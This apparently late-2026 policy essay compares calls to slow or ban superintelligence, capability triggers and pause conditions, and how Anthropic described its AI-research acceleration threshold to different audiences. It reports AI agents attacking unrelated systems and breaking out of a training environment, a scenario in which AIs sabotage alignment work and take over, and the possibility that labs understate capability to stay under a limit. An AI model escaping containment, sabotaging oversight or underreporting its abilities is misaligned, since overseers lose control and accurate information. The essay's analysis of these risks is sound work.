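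In practice, a ban on superintelligence differs less from a pause. Nobody knows exactly which training run would produce superintelligence, so a government enforcing the ban would have to stop companies some way short of it. A wider safety margin makes the ban more like a pause and makes the forecast date of superintelligence matter more.

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence through a treaty. In June, Miotti (2026) argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". A commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI proposes that Britain ban developing superintelligence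 at home and then build a coalition of countries to prohibit it worldwide.

Countries have an interest in a treaty against building superintelligence only if their leaders believe that nobody could control it. A government that thought it could control a superintelligence would have a strong reason to build one. Campaigners for a treaty may therefore need to focus more on persuading leaders that superintelligence can't be controlled than on persuading them of when it will arrive.

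Some legislators already support a ban on superintelligence. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham's government to back one proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In the United States, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI and create a Department of AI. Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

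### From Plan A to shared limits

The most detailed proposal of 2026 is Plan A, which six authors set out in July in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. They think companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, and they want the world to delay superintelligence until 2040.

In their scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. All AI research becomes public, so that each country can see what the others are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and they all advance slowly together. The countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase adapted from nuclear deterrence. It presumably means that each side could destroy the other's AI data centres if the other broke the deal.

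Plan A describes itself as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", although it does try to predict what would happen if governments carried it out. The year 2040 is easy to mistake for a forecast, as 2027 was in the group's earlier title. Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

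Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic a few days earlier, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the American government. Amodei's own reasons were that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

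He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, as banks sometimes do for their supervisors. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps could overlap or happen in a different order.

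Two stronger calls followed in November. Lifland and colleagues, who now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, wanted an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, told Patel that AIs could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are "in a much better place".

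On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to OpenAI's suggestion for measuring progress.

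| Call | Forecast | Addressee | Action | Trigger | End condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, AI Futures Project, July | AI smarter than people within 1 to 10 years | The United States, China and other governments | Develop superintelligence slowly and publicly | An agreement, as soon as possible; 2029 in the scenario | Superintelligence in 2040, in the scenario |
| Amodei, September | A swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | AI companies, then governments | Improve models more slowly and admit outside evaluators | Already met: faster AI research and misbehaving agents | None fixed; even an extra year or two would help |
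| Miotti, September | A closing window: "While We Still Can" | Governments | Prohibit superintelligence | None: act before another warning shot | None in the demand itself |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | The AI industry, then governments | Pause, or at least slow down substantially | The forecast | An international agreement takes over from the pause |
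| Christiano, in Mowshowitz, November | Potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months | Unclear: "us" | Pause | The forecast | Much better alignment and security |
| Altman and Brockman, OpenAI, November | None; the limits depend on ability | All leading AI companies | Agree on limits to AI's abilities relative to people's | A model reaches a capability threshold | Proof of sufficient safeguards, after which the next limit applies |
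| Kaplan, December | None | AI companies | Work together on shared measures | Loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is not enough alone | None: the proposal is about measurement |

Lifland and colleagues' call depends most on when a superhuman AI researcher arrives. They write that if one arrives in 2027, a pause or a substantial slowdown is "incredibly urgent", because companies are not on track to align it. A misaligned system could then build its own successors. If the AI researcher arrived in 2040, companies might have time to solve the alignment problem without a pause.

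The new date also affected who could act in time. In the scenario the group published in July, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029, about two years after the new date for the superhuman researcher. Companies can stop a training run much faster than governments can negotiate a treaty, so it makes sense to ask the industry to act first. But in *AI 2040* the group had said that it did not expect the leading company to slow down unilaterally, so its November call depends on the leading companies stopping together.

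Amodei and Christiano both mention six to 12 months, but Christiano wants a pause and Amodei does not. They have different events in mind, since people could probably recover from a hijacked internet, whereas an AI takeover might be permanent. They also disagree about what companies can safely do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Evidence about alignment would therefore be more likely to change his mind than an earlier date.

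Altman and Brockman's proposal does not depend on a particular date. If models reach the first threshold in 2027, the limit applies then, and if progress stalls before that threshold, it never applies. Altman and Brockman can therefore make the proposal without saying when they expect superintelligence, and people who disagree about the timing can still adopt it.

### Why a company may refuse to slow down alone

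In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years, according to Fortune (2026). Quartz summarised the same essay as having an "uncomfortable thesis", that the prize is so valuable that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down. An outsider might wonder why someone who believes both things does not stop developing AI.

Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, are equally likely to build superintelligence first. The risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if the winner hurried and 5 percent if it took its time. If only Alpha slows down, Beta wins and the risk is still 20 percent, so Alpha has lost its business without reducing the risk. The risk falls to 5 percent only if both slow down.

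A developer that slows down alone can increase the overall risk. If Alpha's hurried system would carry a 10 percent risk and Beta's a 30 percent risk, and each is equally likely to win the race, the overall risk is 20 percent. If Alpha drops back, the risk rises to 30 percent. The AI Futures Project suspects that the heads of the leading companies reason this way, each perhaps believing that his own company is the least dangerous, though they cannot all be right.

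A nearer date strengthens the case for all companies to slow down together, but it also gives any one company more to lose by slowing down first. If superintelligence were 30 years away, a company could lose a year and catch up later. If it is one year away and the first system can quickly improve itself, a company that loses that year may never catch up.

OpenAI has written a similar concern into its safety rules. Its 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", Fortune (2025) reported. This means that how strict OpenAI is depends partly on the least careful of its serious competitors. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

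The example of Alpha and Beta leaves out how one company can influence another, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his strategy. A practice that helps with hiring is also much easier to copy than one that delays a product by a year.

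According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment. This showed that a company can stop for a while, though OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in November as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). That acceleration is consistent with wanting all companies to slow down together, but it also shows how little effect the call to slow down had had by then.

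Companies may also be unable to agree on their own. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. His November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Such a law would remove Alpha's main reason for hurrying, at least with respect to competitors in the same country.

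### The case against slowing down

A slowdown would delay whatever good AI can do. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that would have been untreatable 50 years ago. If companies would otherwise build AI smarter than people between 2027 and 2036, as Plan A forecasts, waiting until 2040 means a delay of roughly four to 13 years. People could still use less advanced AI in the meantime, so they would still get some of the benefits.

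A rough calculation shows how much safety a delay would have to buy. About 60 million people die each year, out of about eight billion. Suppose superintelligence would prevent every one of these deaths. Even on that extremely hopeful assumption, a year's delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than

60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points.

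If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and such a reduction would easily meet either threshold. The calculation includes only people alive today, and it assumes that researchers use the time well and that nobody else builds superintelligence during the delay.

Opponents of a slowdown most often attack the last of these assumptions. Amodei wrote in January that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and that he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. By September he was proposing talks with those countries, though he still wants to keep the controls on chip exports to China.

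Lifland and colleagues think racing ahead would probably help China too, because if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. A pause would allow time for better security, but it would have to include China eventually, because Chinese laboratories could use the same time to catch up on their own. Its success would then depend on whether each country could detect a secret project in the other. That may be harder than counting missiles, because a data centre that trains a dangerous model can look much like one that runs an ordinary business.

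A slowdown could also concentrate power. Altman and Brockman argue that competition between companies helps prevent this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting the AI industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing it. A limit that held every company in its current position would preserve Anthropic's lead. This is a good reason for legislators rather than Amodei to set the pace, but it is not a reason to oppose a slowdown.

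Plan A puts more weight on the power that a race would create. If a company aligned its superintelligence, a handful of people, or even one person, would control the only such system in the world for some months. The plan therefore lets dozens of companies catch up. However, publishing all AI research would also help anyone planning a secret project. Enforcing the deal would also give the American and Chinese governments so much power over everyone else's computing that they might dominate the world in a company's place.

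Finally, the forecasts may be wrong. Mowshowitz, who supports slowing down, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. Fortune notes that Amodei has predicted AI's capabilities largely accurately but its effects less so. That record gives more support to his warning about what a swarm might be able to do than to his estimate of the damage.

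Doubts about when transformative AI will arrive weaken some calls more than others. Christiano's and the AI Futures Project's requests for an immediate pause are much less urgent if the danger is 20 years away. Two other proposals depend less on the date, because Amodei's call also rests on agents that have already misbehaved, and Altman and Brockman's limits would apply only once a model reached them.

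### Starting a slowdown by date or by ability

A date is a simple trigger for a law because everyone knows when it will arrive and no company can hide or manipulate it. But a law that took effect on 1 January 2028 would be too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in mid-2027, and years too early if one arrived in 2035. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 may allow, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

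A capability trigger adjusts to the actual rate of progress. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, commits the company to measuring whether its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out large cyberattacks or speed up AI research. If a model passes a danger threshold, OpenAI will not deploy it without sufficient safeguards. If this rule covers only release to customers, it does little about the danger that most concerns Lifland and colleagues, because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research.

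Someone also has to measure what the models can do. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the highest risk rating in its framework, in one of its models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) then cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such assessments. Bilge writes for ControlAI, which wants a ban, but the report came from the newspaper. Even if other staff took over the work, a company that can reorganise its own assessors is a poor judge of whether it should stop.

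Companies also need a measure that they can compare with one another. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Before each word, the model gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Real models use pieces of words, but the method is the same.) If the N words that actually follow had been given probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

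loss = −[ln(p₁) + ln(p₂) + … + ln(p<sub>N</sub>)] / N

and perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>. A model that gave two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower scores.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores even though they help competitors see where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks perplexity is better for this purpose than the amount of computing power a company uses. Much of the recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently. If efficiency triples each year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, then after two years a company that keeps to a fixed limit on computing power can train a model that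 would once have needed nine times the limit.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, companies can easily game it, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code through rewards for good results. Companies measure loss before this stage begins, so a company could stay at the limit and still make its models far more capable.

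Companies usually want to make their models look better than they are, but under a limit they would gain by making them look worse, for instance by choosing test text that is unusually hard to predict. Outside evaluators could prevent this by choosing the text themselves, but they would need to add other tests to solve the problem of reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three other measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. The first is closer to what Lifland and colleagues fear than perplexity is. It can also change very quickly, as it did at Anthropic in 2026, so an inspector who checked once a year could miss the moment it passed a threshold.

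Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This would tie the limit to a safeguard, and a company could raise its own limit by getting better at monitoring. But they have not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair description of the proposal when it appeared, since it would not have limited OpenAI that day, but it would no longer be fair if the companies agreed on a number and let outsiders check it.

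The conditions for ending a pause need the same precision. Under the 2023 letter, laboratories could have resumed training after six months even if they had learned nothing. A condition such as "broad scientific consensus" avoids this, but a few determined critics could keep a ban in place indefinitely, or a government could declare a consensus that did not exist. One compromise is to name the tests a company must pass and require legislators to review those tests by a fixed date.

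Even a purely capability-based system needs a forecast, because someone has to decide how soon it must be ready. If a model could cross the first threshold in 2027, the companies have to agree on the tests and give the evaluators access before then. If that is unlikely to happen before 2035, there is time to try several measures and discard any that companies learn to game.

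## One claim before several audiences

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes a capability trigger, a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Between August and November 2026, Anthropic told the public, an outside evaluator and investors how close it was to this threshold, and journalists reported parts of the story. These accounts are unusually easy to compare because they all describe the same company's research and were given within a few months of each other.

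### What the threshold is and what crossing it requires

Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's overall capabilities start improving twice as fast. The documents of late 2026 mostly concern the second test.

Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple every year, the combined yearly gain is ninefold. At double the pace, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

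Anthropic must "observe or expect" this doubling relative to the fastest pace it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research. Automation, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In July 2026 Anthropic added that AI does not count if it only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. The company could therefore fall short of the threshold even if AI made its research twice as fast as it would otherwise be.

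Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to research much stronger protection against theft, to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and to test Claude's alignment systematically. It would report its progress publicly, with outside review. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One recommendation is that a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even its own chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

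The company does promise to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither situation seems likely while rivals are close behind and have not all shown that their safeguards work.

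### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months. The company wrote in the public version of its August 2026 report, which covered models up to 15 July, that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two".

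METR was right about this, because "less than two" could describe 1.1 as well as 1.97. The public version did warn, in a line SiliconANGLE quoted, that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before, but even a careful reader could not tell that one indicator was within 2 percent of the threshold.

Anthropic did not admit in the private version that it had crossed the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

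News outlets emphasised different parts of the public version. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that research was significantly faster but not twice as fast. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) focused on the company raising its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and not slowing development broadly. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic did not believe the speed-up was a risk.

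### Three versions of the share-offering document

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public files a form S-1, which describes its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June and filed a public version on 26 October. *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported that the public version was 338 pages long and listed recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, among its risk factors.

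Anthropic then amended the document twice. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the versions.

| Version | Noticing an acceleration | The threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | The company might not notice one until after it had happened | No warning that the company was about to meet it |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past | The company "may imminently meet" it |
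| 10 November | The same | The company has met it, judging by the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress |

The words "may imminently meet" therefore come from the first amendment, not the original filing. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, confirms that Anthropic added this passage on 2 November. In the same amendment, the company wrote that it had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold. It also had no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if this became technically possible.

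On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the technical report for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model had probably not met the threshold. A day later, it told investors that the company had met it. Both statements can be true, because the report was about one model and Anthropic was telling investors where its research is heading.

The second statement is a forecast. Anthropic has good reason to rely on forecasts, because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But it did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much they would speed up progress, or when. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only the company's safety pages could have missed the news.

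The consequences of such a forecast are also unclear. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If only future models will cross it, Anthropic could argue that the rule does not apply yet. The company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

The share-offering document presents faster research as an opportunity too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the October version as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, since Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without such improvement. Mowshowitz also thinks the company plays down the danger and tries to sound as much like an ordinary business as possible.

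### METR's estimate

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, but did not ask to use those models. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's AI.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

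The main published evidence is an index that combines many tests of AI. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

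Even a true doubling on this index might not meet Anthropic's threshold. METR compared recent progress with the company's average pace over 19 months, which included a rather slow period. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained pace, which could be faster than that average.

METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of this figure. If the figure is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

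Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could describe the kinds of missing evidence, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable.

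Scripps News summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", leaving out both the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) included both in a summary only a few paragraphs long, so even a short summary has room for them.

The table compares the main accounts.

| Account | Audience | Number | Hedging | Stated danger | Requested action | Legal duty |
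|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Risk Report, August | Anyone | Less than 2 | "less confident" than before | Misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" | None; Anthropic explains why it is continuing | Voluntary policy |
| Private version, August | METR and Anthropic's staff | Just under 2; METR calculates 1.97 from one indicator | May exceed 2 | Catastrophic risk low | Check the reasoning | Voluntary policy; reviewers must keep secrets |
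| Share-offering document, October–November | Investors and their regulator | None; threshold of 2 met by 10 November | Rests on expected models | People may lose the ability to understand and control some of the work | Consider buying shares | Securities law, with liability for misleading investors |
| METR's assessment, November | Anyone | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise | No obvious bottleneck to further acceleration | None in the main conclusions | Agreement that lets Anthropic redact |
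| Scripps News, November | General public | About 2 | "around" | None in its summary | None; mentions others' calls for a slowdown | None specific to this claim |

Almost every number in the table is close to two, but some readers learn much more than others about how uncertain that figure is. None of these accounts includes a call to slow down, although in September Amodei had given the same acceleration as his first reason for a slowdown. In June, two Anthropic employees had written that Claude produced more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software, and Fortune (2026) reported their essay as a call for an industry-wide pause.

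### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026) roughly estimated how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Researchers improve algorithms, while the growth in computing power for training depends mostly on spending. Let a be the share of normal progress that comes from better algorithms, and s the factor by which algorithmic progress has sped up. If computing power grows at its old rate and total progress doubles, then

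(1 − a) + a × s = 2, so s = 1 + 1/a.

If algorithms normally account for half of all progress, s is 3, and if they account for two-thirds, s is 2.5. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 but widens the range to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the acceleration is or how much of it comes from AI.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that experiments and labour matter about equally, so that

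speed of algorithmic progress = √(computing power for experiments × labour).

If AI speeds up only the labour, doubling algorithmic progress requires four times as much labour and tripling it requires nine times as much, which gives the four- to ninefold range.

The last step accounts for good ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, AI must be speeding up labour about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. This is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, who would have to divide up the work and wait for one another.

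The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. If labour had a weight of 70 percent and experiments 30 percent, instead of 50 percent each, the required speed-up would fall from between four and nine times to between 2.7 and 4.8 times. With the weights reversed, it would rise to between 10 and 39 times. If progress had sped up only 1.4 times, which is METR's figure when other companies' models are included, a speed-up of about 3.2 times would be enough, assuming equal weights and that algorithms supply half of normal progress.

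Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about 12-fold. But that figure came from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In April, Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even that very unlikely if it meant AI was as useful as making employees four times as fast at everything.

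The amount of code staff produce is not a reliable check either. In a discussion of a model by Kwa, another METR researcher, one commenter argued that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work they cannot skip, making the coding instantaneous would at most double their useful output. By this reasoning, the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic's engineers had reported by June would mean either that AI had sped up the other work too or that much of the extra code added little.

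Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold, and that a simple extrapolation pointed to superintelligence within a year. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it based this on the progress it expected rather than the progress METR had measured, which Cotra had relied on.

### Why the accounts differ

The two versions of the August report are the most useful for distinguishing between the possible explanations. Anthropic wrote both about the same models, so new evidence cannot explain why it told only METR and its own staff that the acceleration might exceed a factor of two.

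Confidentiality doesn't convincingly explain that difference either. Competitors might learn something from an exact figure, but Anthropic could have written "close to two" without revealing how it had made its research faster. That leaves two explanations. The writer may have simplified for a general audience, or the company may have preferred not to seem close to its own threshold shortly before selling shares. Either could have produced the same sentence, so telling them apart would require seeing earlier drafts or the discussions about them.

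Confidentiality is a better explanation for the redactions in METR's assessment. Anthropic told METR that the missing material could help other developers accelerate, and competitors would want to see its estimates of algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But they also prevent outsiders from disputing the company's conclusions, so it would again be hard to tell a sincere reason from a self-serving one.

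New evidence explains part of the change between August and November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the estimates rose as Anthropic finished more models, from at least 1.5 in September to about 1.7, and to about 1.9 in METR's assessment. But one indicator had already implied 1.97 in August, so the public statements changed more than the evidence did.

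Securities law probably explains some of the wording in the share-offering document. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred. This gave Anthropic a strong reason to add, on 2 November, that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration. The law does not explain as clearly why Anthropic decided on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The company may have finished analysing its data, responded to METR's assessment from five days earlier, or answered a question from the regulator. The regulator normally publishes its correspondence with a company after reviewing a filing, so outsiders may eventually be able to check whether it asked such a question.

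No simple strategy explains all the documents. Anthropic would have had little reason to write "less than two" in August if it was trying to impress investors with its rapid progress. If it was trying to reassure them, it is unlikely that it would have announced during a share offering that it had met a threshold for dangerous acceleration. Its aims may have changed over time, but that explanation would fit almost anything the company wrote.

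### A comparison with OpenAI

OpenAI has also been vaguer with the public than with a business partner. In a 2024 essay for general readers, Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", but he gave no test for recognising it. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly agreed in 2023 to define AGI as AI that could generate about $100 billion in profits.

Here the milestone changes with the audience, whereas Anthropic kept the same threshold but described the distance to it differently. New evidence probably doesn't explain the difference between the contract and the essay, because the contract's financial definition came first. Tailoring to the audience is enough to explain it, because a contract needs a test that both sides can apply and an essay about the future does not. Altman may also have found the vagueness useful, but there is no way to tell from the texts.

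This comparison is looser than the one for Anthropic because AGI and superintelligence are different milestones and OpenAI's statements span several years. But in both cases, the general public received the least precise version.

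## What happens when the forecast date moves or passes

A forecaster who asks people to act by a certain date may later have to move the date, or explain why it passed without the predicted event. Since publishing *AI 2027* in April 2025, the AI Futures Project has moved its dates several times, both later and earlier, and has explained its reasons each time. Readers can use its record to check what happens to a call for action when its forecast date changes.

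### The scenario and its authors' own dates

In *AI 2027*, AI systems get steadily better at programming through 2025 and 2026. By early 2027 they do almost all the programming at OpenBrain, the scenario's leading American company, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. AI then takes over the research too, and within about a year it is much better than the best people at every intellectual task. When staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment work, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

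*AI 2027* has two endings. In the one the team considered more likely, the committee keeps racing. The AIs design successors that share their own goals, robots build factories that make more robots, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, a slowdown of a few months is enough to make the American AI safe. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had tried to write a good ending in which alignment took longer, but could not make the international politics seem realistic.

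*AI 2027*'s authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, but their median forecasts were later. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began writing in January 2024. By the time the scenario came out, his median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that they kept the story in 2027 partly because "it would be annoying to change". It suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events would move more slowly in about four out of five futures.

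### Later dates in 2025, earlier dates in 2026

The group's dates moved later during 2025, and in December it replaced the model behind its forecasts. The new model starts from METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. The group extends the trend in these measurements until the tasks are so long that AI could do all of a company's programming. It then adjusts for growth in computing power and staff, and for AI's help with its own development.

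With Lifland's settings, the forecast date for the full automation of programming moved from January 2027 in one version of the old model to December 2031 in the new one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains this delay of about five years. About two years came from expecting less help from AI before full automation, partly because the old model contained a bug and did not account for software improvements getting harder to find. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and counting the computing power that experiments need added another. The rest came from new parameter estimates. Only about 0.6 of a year reflected AI doing worse on METR's tests than the group had expected.

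The group postponed its forecast mostly to correct its own mistakes, rather than because progress had been slow. Outside critics had pointed out some of the old model's problems. Lifland had also given a personal forecast later than the model's, to allow for undiscovered errors.

A single assumption can still move the date a long way. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents an alternative to the group's model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. Its objection to the larger model is that one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of task length comes faster than the last, could move the predicted date for the automation of programming from 2028 to 2049.

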